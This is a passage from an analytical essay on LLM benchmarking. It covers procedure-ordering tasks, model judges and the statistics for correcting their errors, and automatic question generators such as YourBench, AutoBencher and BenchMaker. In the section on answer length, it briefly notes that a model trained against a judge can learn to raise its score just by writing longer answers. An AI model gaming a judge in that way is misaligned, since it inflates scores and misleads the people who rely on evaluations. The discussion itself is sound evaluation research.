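Longer procedures are harder to put in order. GPT-5.6-sol got 86.8% of two-step procedures exactly right, but only 33.1% of those with nine or more steps. Its closeness score fell much less, from 86.8% to 76.6%. Its wrong answers on the longest procedures therefore averaged about 65% for closeness, which is roughly what a model would get for misplacing two steps in a ten-step procedure.

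A wrong step can be easier to find in a longer procedure. Gemini 3 Flash's T3 score rose from 68.5% on four-step procedures to 80.3% on those with nine or more steps, perhaps because a longer procedure makes it clearer which steps belong.

### A distractor that also works

Suppose a T2 question hides the cornstarch step of the cake-flour procedure, and the closest step from another procedure is "Add two tablespoons of cornstarch to the flour." Both options work. A perfect solver can't know which one the page used, so it gets the question right half the time. If one question in five had a distractor like this, a perfect solver would score 90%.

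T3 can go wrong more seriously. Suppose the program replaces the sifting step with "Whisk the flour and cornstarch until evenly mixed." All four steps are now fine, but the solver still has to pick a wrong one, so even a perfect solver must guess and is right a quarter of the time. If one question in five had this flaw, a perfect solver would average 85%.

It's hard to say how often this happens in StepBench, because Rahmani and colleagues report human checks of the task filter, the edited procedures and the judge, but not of the distractors. Zhang and colleagues, whose step questions are the closest comparison, also picked distractors by similarity and kept only 47% of the questions after a human check. StepBench searches for the nearest match among about 31,000 steps, and a better search is more likely to find a step that does the same job as the correct one.

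*HellaSwag-Pro* (2025) handles this risk in two stages when making its Chinese questions. A score cut-off removes endings that were intended as wrong but might be right, and human annotators then choose the most confusing of the rest.

### More than one right order

A procedure for a jam sandwich might have four steps: butter one slice of bread, spread jam on another, press the slices together, and cut the sandwich in half. Of the 24 possible orders, two make a sandwich in the normal way, because it doesn't matter whether the butter or the jam comes first. The reference answer has only one of these two orders, so a perfect solver with no preference between them will match it half the time.

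Partial credit reduces the penalty but doesn't remove it. Kendall's tau, one of the measures Anika and Miah use in *Evaluating LLMs' Reasoning Over Ordered Procedural Steps*, is the number of step pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. The sandwich has six pairs. If the solver starts with the jam and the reference starts with the butter, the answer is still good, but five pairs match and one doesn't, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

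Tau still helps distinguish a muddled order from a slightly different one. Given three worked examples, Llama 3.1 8B put only 45% of recipe steps in their exact positions, but its tau of 0.83 means that more than nine in ten pairs of steps were in the right order.

Anika and Miah's filter for strictly ordered recipes kept 1,740 out of 5,000, but the recipe they print to illustrate the task still has some steps that can be reordered. To make this apple and cheese casserole, the cook mixes butter, sugar and cheese, adds flour, puts the apples in a buttered dish, spreads the mixture over them, and bakes. The apples could go into the dish before the mixing, between the two mixing steps or after them, so there are at least three valid orders. The last step listed is "serves 4-6", which is not an instruction.

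Wu, Spangher and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Multimodal Procedural Knowledge by Sequencing Multimodal Instructional Manuals*, asked crowd workers for other valid orders of existing procedures. Given only the text, the workers found at least one for 49 of 300 wikiHow procedures and 12 of 100 recipes. If the wikiHow rate of 16% held for StepBench, and each of those procedures had exactly two valid orders, a perfect solver would score about 92%. Most of GPT-5.6-sol's shortfall from 100% would then come from its own mistakes.

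But Wu and colleagues had picked their 300 procedures because the order seemed to matter, so 16% is probably too low for wikiHow in general. StepBench's two-step procedures also suggest a higher share. GPT-5.6-sol gets 13.2% of them wrong, and a model that writes working procedures 92.1% of the time seems unlikely to make that many real mistakes when ordering only two steps. If all of those errors came from procedures where either order works, and the model chose between the orders at random, about 26% of the two-step procedures would work in either order. Some of the errors could also come from wrong references, since GPT-4.1 had edited the steps and sometimes changed their order.

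Multiple valid orders could explain the 33.1% score on the longest procedures. A perfect solver would score about the same if each procedure had three equally good orders, and the casserole procedure has three with only six steps. The overall score of 63.0% is harder to explain this way. For a perfect solver to score that low, about 74% of all procedures would need two valid orders, or a smaller share would need more than two. That seems like a lot for procedures with a median of four steps, so GPT-5.6-sol probably makes some ordering mistakes, though on far fewer than 37% of the procedures.

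Comparisons between models are more reliable than the scores, because interchangeable steps lower every model's score and the models that do well on T4 also tend to write better whole procedures. Even so, a model has an advantage if it was trained on the wikiHow page or shares GPT-4.1's tendencies, and this could explain a gap of a few points. Recording all the valid orders would solve most of the problem, but Wu and colleagues needed people to do it for 400 procedures, and StepBench has 6,885.

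## Scoring written instructions with a model judge

Most how-to goals have too many right answers to list in advance. The oldest automatic way to score a written answer is to count the words it shares with a reference answer. ROUGE, designed for summaries, and BLEU, designed for translations, both work this way.

Neither measure works well for instructions. The cake-flour reference, as printed by Rahmani and colleagues, has 27 words. If a model copies it but replaces "cornstarch" with "sugar" both times, the answer has 25 of the 27 words (93%) but produces sweetened flour. Another model might write: "Put two tablespoons of cornstarch in an empty measuring cup, fill the rest with plain flour, and whisk." This makes good cake flour but has only nine of the reference's words (33%). *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) already described both measures as ineffective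 for open-ended questions and proposed model judges instead.

Perplexity, another measure that takes little compute, is low when a model gives the reference text a high probability. For each of five training runs, Chang and colleagues ranked nine saved versions of the model by perplexity and by their judge's scores. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.92 in one run but only 0.23 in another.

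### What counts as a critical failure

Chang and colleagues' scoring method, How2Score, gives the judge the goal, the materials list, the reference and the model's answer. The judge then lists every critical failure it finds, meaning any missing step, harmful extra step, contradiction or severe vagueness that would ruin the instructions. Rahmani and colleagues use the same definition in their version, StepEval.

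One StepBench goal is to blur the background in Zoom's mobile app. The reference ends with opening the background menu and tapping "Blur". Llama 3.1 8B's answer gets to the right menu but then has the user choose or upload a background picture. StepEval fails this answer because the user ends up with a new background instead of a blurred one.

Claude 4.5 Opus's answer to the apartment sale task in How2Bench is acceptable, and the judge passed it, although it never gives the reference's figure of 30 days. It says that the notary prepares the sale only after "the statutory waiting period expires". This wording is arguably better than the reference because it would still be right in a country with a different period.

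The valid-plan rate is the share of answers with no critical failure:

valid-plan rate = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N) / N

N is the number of answers. Each v is 1 if the judge lists no critical failures for that answer and 0 otherwise, so an answer with one failure counts the same as an answer with five.

What counts as a critical failure is less clear than the definition suggests. Some of the worked examples in StepEval's prompt are sensible, such as the one where sitting on a chair instead of cross-legged doesn't spoil a meditation. But another example treats a repeated shampooing step in a head-lice treatment as a critical failure, although washing the hair twice would hardly prevent the treatment from working.

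The judge can also be inconsistent. For a laboratory procedure that copies DNA, the reference gives the temperatures and times for the heating machine. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote to run a program "optimized for" the job, and the judge failed it for leaving out the settings. Claude 4.5 Opus also left them out, writing only "appropriate cycling conditions", but the judge passed it. GPT-5 refused to give the laboratory steps, which also counts as a failure, so the score partly depends on which requests a model refuses.

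### How well the judges agree with people

To test How2Score, Chang and colleagues had three people label the same 200 answers. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. In the early pilots, which collected 300 labels, it was only 0.273. Many annotators treated any difference from the reference as critical, or missed obvious failures because the text read well. After Chang and colleagues improved the training material, added a qualification test and chose the three people who understood the task best, alpha rose to 0.593.

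About half of the 200 answers were valid, so two random labels would differ about half the time. An alpha of 0.593 therefore means that two annotators differed, on average, on about 20% of the answers. On roughly 60 of the 200, one of the three annotators must have disagreed with the other two. The annotators were selected for applying the rules well, and the answers were about everyday tasks that need no specialised knowledge, so the study provides little evidence of how well people or models can judge the DNA procedure.

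When the annotators also had to agree on where the first failure occurred, alpha was only 0.307. People can often agree that a set of instructions is broken without agreeing on which step broke it, so How2Score reduces the judge's list to a yes or no.

Chang and colleagues tried five leading models as judges. The models agreed with the human majority on 76.5% to 83.0% of the answers, and GPT-5 did best. They then trained a smaller judge, How2Judge, by fine-tuning Qwen3 8B on GPT-5's verdicts. They collected about 73,000 verdicts and left out any that changed when they ran GPT-5 again. Rahmani and colleagues trained an 8B judge in much the same way, on 82,000 verdicts, and ran a similar human study.

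| | How2Score | StepEval |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha among the annotators | 0.593 | 0.612 |
| One annotator's agreement with the other two | 84.7–88.5% | 87.2–90.5% |
| GPT-5's agreement with the human majority | 83.0% | 85.5% |
| Small judge's agreement with the human majority | 80.5% | 82.5% |
| … on answers that people called valid | 81.4% | 84.8% |
| … on answers that people called failing | 79.6% | 80.2% |
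| Small judge's agreement with GPT-5 | 90.5% | 92% |

The small judges are nearly as good as GPT-5. On How2Score, the 2.5-point difference amounts to five answers out of 200. The judges may be closer to the human annotators than the table shows, because in the StepEval study each annotator's figure leaves out answers on which the other two disagreed, while the judges' figures include them.

Reproducibility is a better reason than cost to use a small judge. Anyone can download the small judge and get the same verdicts years later, even if OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-5. The savings are small, since GPT-5 can score all 7,000 How2Bench answers for about $15.

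### How2Bench across sizes and training stages

How2Judge passed 68.0% of GPT-5's answers, 64.3% of Claude 4.5 Opus's and 56.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The best open model in the main comparison, Qwen3 32B, scored 46.0%.

Chang and colleagues also scored the Olmo models. The Allen Institute for AI publishes versions of these models saved throughout training. Pretraining uses a huge amount of general text, midtraining uses a smaller, more carefully chosen collection, and post-training teaches the model to follow instructions.

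| Model | First version tested | End of pretraining | After midtraining | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2 1B | 0.1% | 1.6% | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.1% | 10.4% | 22.3% | 27.4% |
| Olmo 2 32B | 1.8% | 17.7% | 35.5% | 40.6% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 4.1% | 21.6% | 24.9% | 30.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 6.2% | 31.0% | 38.3% | 43.2% |

Scores rise with model size and nearly always with further training, so the benchmark can measure progress in models far weaker than GPT-5. Formatting explains little of this improvement. At the end of pretraining, the judge failed nearly 90% of Olmo 2 7B's answers, but only about 10% had the wrong number of steps. Formatting may, however, explain the 1B model's slight drop after post-training, when 37% of its answers had the wrong number of steps.

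A judge might favour models from its own family. To test this, Chang and colleagues collected answers from GPT, Gemini and Claude models and scored them with How2Judge, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus. All four judges ranked the models in the same order, which is reassuring. But a judge could still favour its own family by a couple of points without changing the order, since GPT-5 leads Claude by 3.7 points and Gemini by 11.9 on How2Judge's scores. Comparing the gaps between models under each judge would be a more sensitive test. *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* offers a statistical model that estimates such biases along with the scores.

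How2Bench scores depend heavily on the judge, so they mean little unless the judge is named. For the same answers from Qwen3 8B, How2Judge gave 38.5%, GPT-5 gave 32.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 20.1%.

An answer's length can also affect its score. In early experiments, Chang and colleagues found that padding an answer could raise its score even when they tried to add no new information. They therefore had every model write a fixed number of short steps, but some of the effect remained. For each extra percentage point of length relative to the reference, the odds of passing were about 1.5% higher. At that rate, an answer with an even chance of passing would have a 54% chance if it were ten points longer. Some longer answers may be better because they include a temperature or a time that the shorter ones leave out. But a model trained against the judge can also learn to raise its score just by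 writing more. StepBench's prompt for whole procedures sets no limit on length or on the number of steps.

### StepBench's written answers

In StepBench, the 8B StepEval judge scores two kinds of written answer: whole procedures and single next steps.

| Model | Next step | Whole procedure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 79.7% | 92.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, temperature 0 | 77.0% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, temperature 1 | 77.7% | 83.0% |
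| Command A Reasoning | 70.0% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3 32B, thinking | 73.3% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.7% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.3% | 73.5% |
| Command A | 70.7% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 71.5% | 66.2% |
| GLM-4 9B | 65.9% | 60.6% |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 67.4% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.4% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 64.1% | 11.2% |

GPT-5.6-sol does better on whole procedures than on single steps, which looks odd but is probably explained largely by how single steps are scored. The software replaces the original step in the reference with the model's step, and the judge checks the resulting procedure as a whole. For example, if the model receives only the first cake-flour step, it might continue with "Replace two tablespoons of the flour with cornstarch." This is a good next step, but the reference's own cornstarch step is still there, so the combined procedure adds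 cornstarch twice, and the judge may fail it.

Qwen3 4B's 11.2% is also strange, given its 64.1% on next steps. The cause could be badly formatted answers that the software couldn't read, but that is a guess.

Across the 14 configurations, whole-procedure scores and exact step-ordering scores have a rank correlation of 0.96. The correlation is still 0.94 with one configuration per model and 0.95 without GPT-5.6-sol. Ordering questions need no judge, so they could be a cheap way to rank models roughly.

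Models that are better at ordering steps also write better procedures, most likely because stronger models do better at everything. Scores on other tasks also correlate with the quality of the written procedures, at 0.95 for choosing the last step from four options and 0.93 for finding a wrong step. The correlation with ordering therefore doesn't show that skill at ordering is the cause. The sample is also small, with 14 configurations, six of them from the Qwen3 family.

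A rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between models' scores. Llama 3.1 8B puts the steps in the exact order for only 16.0% of procedures, compared with 39.8% for Qwen3 8B, yet their whole-procedure scores are within two points of each other. Qwen3 4B orders steps slightly better than its Instruct version but scores 46 points lower on whole procedures.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

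Both teams report the share of answers that the judge passes, which can differ from the share that people would call valid. Given the judge's error rates, simple algebra can convert one into the other.

Let p be the share of a model's answers that the human majority would call valid. How2Judge passes 81.4% of valid answers. It correctly fails 79.6% of bad ones, so it wrongly passes the other 20.4%. The observed score is then:

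observed = 0.814p + 0.204(1 − p)

Qwen3 8B's observed score is 38.5%, so:

p = (0.385 − 0.204) / (0.814 − 0.204) ≈ 0.30

The corrected score is lower, at about 30%, because the judge passes more bad answers than it fails good ones. For GPT-5, the correction raises the score from 68.0% to about 78%. In general, it lowers observed scores below about 52% and raises those above. The order of the models stays the same, but the gaps between their scores grow by about 64%.

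This is a Rogan–Gladen-style correction, one of the two main approaches that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* compares. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that such methods usually assume the judge's accuracy is known exactly, when researchers only have estimates. Here the estimates come from human labels on 102 valid and 98 failing answers. A rough 95% interval for Qwen3 8B's true rate runs from 20% to 40%, which includes the uncorrected score. More test items would hardly narrow the interval, since nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels.

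### Scores that the correction can't explain

StepEval passes 84.8% of the answers that people call valid. If this rate held for every model, a model that wrote only valid procedures would score about 84.8%. But GPT-5.6-sol scores 92.1%, and correcting that score for the judge's errors would put its true rate of valid procedures at about 111%, which is impossible.

Sampling error could explain part of the gap between 84.8% and 92.1%. The judge passed 84 of the 99 answers that people had labelled valid, which gives a 95% interval of about 76% to 91%. For GPT-5.6-sol to score 92.1%, the judge must pass at least 92.1% of the model's valid answers, unless it passes bad answers more readily than good ones. If the judge's true pass rate on the labelled answers were also 92.1%, it would pass 84 or fewer of the 99 only about 1% of the time. Some of the human labels may also be wrong, so some of the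 15 rejected answers may have deserved to fail.

More likely, the judge's accuracy depends on which model's answers it is scoring. How2Bench has the same problem at the low end of the scale. If How2Judge passed 20.4% of all bad answers, no model could score below 20.4%, but Olmo 2 7B scored 10.4% at the end of pretraining and the 1B model never got above 6.4%. Weak models probably write answers so bad that the judge rarely misses the failure, and a very strong model may write procedures so clearly valid that the judge rarely fails them by mistake.

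It is also possible that StepEval misses more of GPT-5.6-sol's failures because they are subtler. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. The judges had to pick the correct one of two answers to a competition maths problem. All nine did worse on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Judging maths is quite different from comparing a recipe with a reference, but StepEval is also a fine-tuned judge, and GPT-5.6-sol is newer than StepEval's teacher model.

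The published figures can't show which explanation is right. Rahmani and colleagues don't say which models wrote the 200 labelled answers, so it isn't clear which models the 84.8% applies to. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that scores can become biased or unstable when a judge's performance is uneven, and its method allows error rates to differ between groups of answers. The most direct solution would be for people to label a random sample of GPT-5.6-sol's own answers.

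### How many human labels a judge can save

A judge is still useful once people have labelled such a sample. Suppose StepEval passes 92% of a model's 6,885 answers. People label 200 of them and call 176 valid (88%), while StepEval passes 182 of the same 200 (91%). The judge's pass rate is three points too high on the sample, so the corrected score is 92 − 3 = 89%. This method, called prediction-powered inference, works even if the judge makes unusual mistakes on this model, because the labels come from that model's answers.

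Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculated how far a judge can reduce the number of human labels needed. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, a tester needs at least 1 − ρ² times as many labels as without it to reach the same precision, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels for the model under test. If ρ² is 0.3, for example, using the judge reduces the number of labels needed by at most 30%.

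They then proved that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it is judging. In that case, the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

For example, suppose 95 out of 100 answers are valid, and the judge grades 95 of the 100 correctly. It catches all five bad answers but wrongly fails five good ones. Only half of the ten answers it fails are bad, so people still have to check how many of those failures are justified. Here ρ² is 0.47, close to the limit.

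The theorem assumes that:

- the true label and the judge's verdict are both a plain yes or no;
- people label a random sample of the answers;
- the estimate has to be right on average, with nothing known in advance about the judge's error rates on this model;
- the calculation uses only labels and verdicts, and ignores what each question is about.

Some of these assumptions can be relaxed. A judge that gives probabilities instead of a yes or no can do somewhat better, but Dorner and colleagues proved a similar limit for prediction-powered inference with such judges. Sampling separately from different groups of questions can also help, although in their tests it rarely beat a factor of two for the strongest models.

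The limit may not apply when judging is much easier than the task. That could be true of how-to benchmarks, since the judge has the reference and the tested model doesn't. On How2Bench, How2Judge agrees with people on 80.5% of answers, and GPT-5's corrected score is about 78%. These figures are too close to tell apart with only 200 human labels, so it isn't clear whether the limit applies to GPT-5. On StepBench, StepEval agrees with people on 82.5% of answers, and GPT-5.6-sol's observed score is 92.1%, so the limit probably applies there.

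Actual savings tend to be smaller than the limit. On the 200 answers in the How2Score study, How2Judge's ρ² is about 0.37, so using it would save at most 37% of the labels on a similar mix of answers. Dorner and colleagues tested judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers. Judges giving yes-or-no verdicts cut the number of labels needed by more than half only when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

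They also showed why a judge that usually agrees with people can still rank models badly. A judge that agrees with people 82.5% of the time can, in the worst case, misstate a model's score by 17.5 points, and the error can differ from model to model. When they used Llama 3 70B, which answers 79% of MMLU questions correctly, to grade the ten best models on MMLU, the order changed considerably. How2Bench's ranking stayed stable under four judges, which suggests that its judge's errors are less harmful, although judges can share the same mistakes.

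Human labels are expensive enough for these savings to matter. Chang and colleagues paid $3,600 to have 200 answers annotated, or about $18 each. At that price, labelling 200 answers from each of StepBench's 14 configurations would cost about $50,000. If a judge halved the number of labels needed, they would still cost about $25,000.

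## Generating questions from any document

The tasks so far mostly hide, swap or shuffle steps that are already on a page, so they need a page with steps. Other generators have a language model write new questions and answers, and can start from any text, such as a textbook chapter or a legal notice. From the cake-flour page, a model might write "How much cornstarch replaces the flour you take out of each cup?" and record the answer as two tablespoons. The answer is also new text, so it can be wrong.

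### YourBench, from document to questions

Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues (2025), in *YourBench*, describe an open-source generator that works in five stages:

1. Software converts web pages, PDFs and Word files into plain text that keeps headings, lists and tables. A model adds a written description of each picture.
2. A program splits the text into chunks. It ends a chunk once the chunk has reached a minimum length and either the topic shifts or the next sentence would make it too long. It also joins chunks from different parts of the document, so that some questions need more than one passage.
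3. Several models each receive a chunk and a summary of the whole document. They write questions, answers and exact quotations that support the answers.
4. A program compares each quotation with the chunk and drops the question if the average match is 85% or lower.
5. A program groups questions that are nearly the same, keeps one from each group, and weights it by the size of the group.

The fourth stage only confirms that the quotation is in the document. A model could correctly quote the step about two tablespoons of cornstarch and still record the answer as three. The weighting is also questionable, because a question generated by five models counts five times as much as a question generated by one, and is probably more obvious.

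Twenty annotators checked 2,000 of the questions and found about 85% valid, meaning clear, sensible and answerable from the text. Questions written by OpenAI's o3 mini were the most often valid, at 96%, but the least varied. Qwen2.5 32B wrote the most varied questions, and 81% of them were valid.

The annotators checked questions with the source passage in front of them, so a question from a how-to page can pass this check and still have no single right answer in a test without the page. For example, "How many times should you sift the flour?" has a clear answer if the page recommends five, but a model answering from memory has no way to identify the recipe.

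### Rebuilding MMLU for less than $15

To test YourBench, Shashidhar and colleagues rebuilt seven subjects of the knowledge test MMLU from a few Wikipedia pages each. This took under five minutes and cost under $2 per subject. They then ran eight open models on both versions. The table gives each model's average over the seven subjects, calculated from the paper's subject scores.

| Model | Original MMLU | Rebuilt version |
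|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84.8% | 73.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 83.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen1 72B | 80.3% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.6% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0% | 66.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 72.4% | 66.2% |
| Qwen1 7B | 62.0% | 59.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.0% | 42.8% |

The order is the same in both columns, as Shashidhar and colleagues report, although the averages printed in the paper are slightly different and would put Qwen2.5 7B second on the rebuilt version. The match involves some luck, because the models in second to fourth place are only about half a point apart on the rebuilt version, where each average has a standard error of about one point. On the original, they are nearly six points apart. The rebuilt test clearly separates strong models from weak ones, but not models closer in strength.

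Across all 56 pairs of model and subject, the rank correlation between the two versions is only 0.30, mostly because the difficulty of each subject changed. Within social science, for example, the models rank in much the same order on both versions.

The changes in difficulty are a bigger concern. Shashidhar and colleagues describe the new questions as consistently harder, but the virology and anatomy questions were easier for seven of the eight models. In social science, Qwen2.5 72B fell from 91% to 52%, and six of the other seven models scored between 46% and 51%. Such different models may have had similar scores because many of the questions have a wrong answer key or make no sense without the source page. The 2,000 questions that people checked came from other documents, so they can't show whether these questions have those flaws.

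### Searching for questions that models get wrong

YourBench takes whatever questions the document offers. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024), in *AutoBencher*, instead search for topics that make a useful test. They score each topic on three measures, using the accuracies of a set of existing models:

- difficulty = 1 − the best model's accuracy
- separability = the average distance between the models' accuracies and their mean
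- novelty = 1 − the rank correlation between the models' accuracies and those predicted from older benchmarks

If three models score 90%, 70% and 50% on a topic, its difficulty is 0.10 and its separability is about 0.13. The search looks for the topic with the highest value of novelty + difficulty + 10 × separability. Separability has a factor of ten because it is usually small.

GPT-4 proposes five topics in a field such as history and writes 50 questions on each. Another model answers the questions. GPT-4 then sees that model's accuracy on each topic and proposes five more topics that should be harder. The process runs for eight rounds. To keep out trivia, a topic in history, economics or science counts only if its Wikipedia article has at least 500,000 views. One run costs about $15.

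GPT-4 writes its questions using information that the tested model doesn't get. For history, it has the relevant Wikipedia articles, and for mathematics, it writes a program that calculates the answer. GPT-4 can therefore write questions that it couldn't reliably answer on its own, and the recorded answers are more trustworthy.

The search found harder questions. The best model's error rate in history was 10.3% on existing MMLU questions and 44.0% on the new ones. When GPT-4 didn't receive the earlier accuracies, the error rate on the new history questions was only 25.7%. In economics, the error rate rose from 5.6% to 32.1%. But the new multilingual questions were much easier than the existing ones. The search also found surprising weaknesses. For example, Google's Gemini Pro usually ranked about 6th in economics but came 16th on Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford.

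A search for questions that models fail can also turn up faulty questions, as adversarial filtering did. Crowd workers found errors in about 5% of AutoBencher's answers, ranging from 3% in mathematics and economics to 7.2% in science. These errors are far too few to explain a 44% error rate. But one of the printed science examples asks for "the 13C / 12C ratio of buried sedimentary organic matter below normal", which is so unclear that a model may fail it despite knowing the geology.

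### Generators with no document

BenchMaker, the generator that Yuan, Feng and colleagues present in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025), writes questions from a description of the ability to be tested, without a source text. A model, by default GPT-4o mini, writes the question, the reasoning, the options and the answer, checking its work after each part. It then answers the question several times. If its most common answer differs from the recorded one, it compares the two lines of reasoning and keeps the better one.

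Asking GPT-4o mini for questions of a given difficulty hardly worked. On one set, the correlation between requested and actual difficulty was 0.02. How often the model failed its own question predicted difficulty much better, with a correlation of about 0.42. BenchMaker therefore uses the questions with the most failures as examples when generating the next ones, so the questions get progressively harder.

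BenchMaker also provides good evidence that faulty questions can be mistaken for hard ones. In tests on mathematics, adding the two correction steps cut the models' error rate on the hardest questions from 62.8% to 51.5%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that wrong answer keys had been making the models look worse than they were.

A finished question costs about half a cent. Across 12 models, scores on the generated questions correlated at 0.967 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. When Yuan and colleagues checked 80 questions by hand, three had the wrong answer and three had no correct option. A judge model caught only three of these six and also flagged two questions that were fine.

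They argue that a few faults needn't spoil a ranking. Let K be the share of faulty questions, and suppose that all models are equally likely to match a wrong answer key. Then:

observed gap = (1 − K) × true gap

With 7.5% faulty questions, a true lead of 4 points shrinks to 3.7, but the order stays the same. This assumes, however, that all models are equally likely to match a wrong answer key. A model that tends to make the same mistakes as the question writer will match more of them.

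In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) return to using documents. They had models write new questions about passages from 12 datasets that already had human-written questions, so that the two sets could be compared. For each section of a document, a model lists the topics worth testing, then writes one question per topic and justifies the answer. When they pooled the questions from several generators, the resulting ranking of models had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from the human-written questions. However, a model had reworded most of the human-written questions to make sense without the passage and had written the incorrect answer options.

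### Models as benchmark designers

*BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares how well language models write benchmarks. It starts from existing benchmarks in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs, and condenses each into a "domain card" that lists its topics, typical terms and a few examples. A designer model then writes a new test from the card, with quotas for difficulty and question format, and a panel of at least ten models answers it. There are nine variants, including Chinese versions and versions with images.

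The designers wrote 16,669 items, and automatic filters removed 1,776 that were ambiguous, badly formed or marked with the wrong answer, leaving 14,893. Two people audited 146 of the items. The table covers the six designers that worked on all nine variants. Discrimination is the correlation between getting an item right and doing well on the rest of the test, so higher is better.

| Designer | Removed by filters | Discrimination | Fatal flaws in the audit |
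|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 0.301 | 0 of 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 | 1 of 24 (4.2%) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8% | 0.213 | 0 of 25 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 | 2 of 25 (8.0%) |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 | 0 of 22 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 14.1% | 0.189 | 2 of 25 (8.0%) |

Overall, five items (3.4%) had fatal flaws. The two raters agreed on 97.3% of the items, but they both flagged only one of the five flawed items and disagreed on the other four. The samples are too small to rank the designers, because a designer with no flaws in 25 items could still have a true rate of 10%. The filter rates are based on far more items, though they depend partly on a model's judgement.

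Skill at answering questions correlated only modestly with skill at designing them, with a rank correlation of 0.37. Only a handful of models took both roles, so the true relationship could be much stronger or absent. Designers with more rejected items also tended to write items that distinguished less well between models. Zheng and colleagues conclude that many tests that look hard are just ambiguous or invalid.

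### When the same models write and judge

*AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) generates much more elaborate tasks, in which an AI agent has to analyse scientific data files. Its two generators, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each plan a task, build the data, work out the answer and then try to solve the task three times from the question and data alone. If any attempt succeeds, or if the task is ambiguous, the generator revises the task, for up to ten rounds. In one task, the solver had to count molecules from the short DNA tags attached to them. The first version was easy, so the generator added realistic copying errors to the tags, and the solver then counted the errors as extra molecules in all three attempts. A finished question cost $22 to $114 on average, depending on the generator and the field.

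The same two models then rated the generated tasks and existing human-made ones from 1 to 5 on three criteria: whether the answer is checkable, whether the task is scientifically useful, and whether it suits an agent that plans and uses tools. These are the average ratings:

| Field | Human-made | By Opus 4.8 | By GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational biology | 3.18 | 3.93 | 4.28 |
| Materials science | 2.54 | 3.87 | 4.06 |
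| Clinical imaging | 2.23 | 3.07 | 4.02 |

The generated tasks have higher average scores in every field, but in materials science the human-made questions scored higher for being checkable, at 4.76 against 3.49 and 3.93 for the generated ones. The human-made questions scored lower on the other two criteria. They test the use of a software library, so they unsurprisingly scored badly as multi-step investigations, which the generators were meant to produce.

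The ratings also don't measure whether the answers are right, because the judges never saw the recorded answers. They can show only that two models rate the tasks as clear, relevant and suitably complicated. The judges mostly agree, but this adds little support because both may rate elaborate tasks higher. There is also slight evidence that each judge favours its own tasks. Both rated GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks higher overall, but in computational biology the gap was 0.58 points when GPT-5.6 Sol judged and only 0.12 when Opus 4.8 did.

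The scores of newer models are better evidence of whether the recorded answers are correct. GPT-6 Astra matched the recorded answer on 96.0% of GPT-5.6 Sol's biology tasks. A model would rarely match a wrong answer by chance, so probably no more than about 4% of those answers are wrong, unless the two OpenAI models make the same mistakes. The best score on Opus 4.8's biology tasks was 81.0%, so many more of those answers could be wrong.

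### Generator bias

A model may write questions that favor itself or its own family. It will tend to choose topics and wording that it handles well, and the mistakes in its answer keys will match the mistakes it makes when answering. *Silencer* (2025) measured this bias by having models take tests written by themselves and by each other. Models generally did better on their own tests, with an average self-bias of 0.103 on one task and 0.058 on another.

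*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) looked mainly at translation, with models both writing the test texts and scoring the results. Both steps introduced bias, and the biases added up, so each model ranked itself higher than its peers ranked it. Part of the bias seems to arise because a model writes repetitive text in languages where it is weak, and handles that text better than other models do. More varied source texts reduced the bias, though not equally for every model.

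Comparing a model's score on its own questions with its score on other models' questions can be misleading, because some models write harder questions. In one BenchBench variant, GPT models scored 2.6 points higher on questions from their own family, while Claude scored 9.1 points lower on questions from its own. Claude's questions may be harder for every model rather than putting Claude at a particular disadvantage.

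It's better to compare the gap between models on each test than one model's scores across tests. Suppose model A scores 70% on its own test and 80% on B's, while B scores 64% on A's test and 82% on its own. A leads B by six points on A's test but trails by two on B's, so each model does better, relative to the other, on the test it wrote. A's scores alone would hide this, because A scores lower on its own test than on B's.

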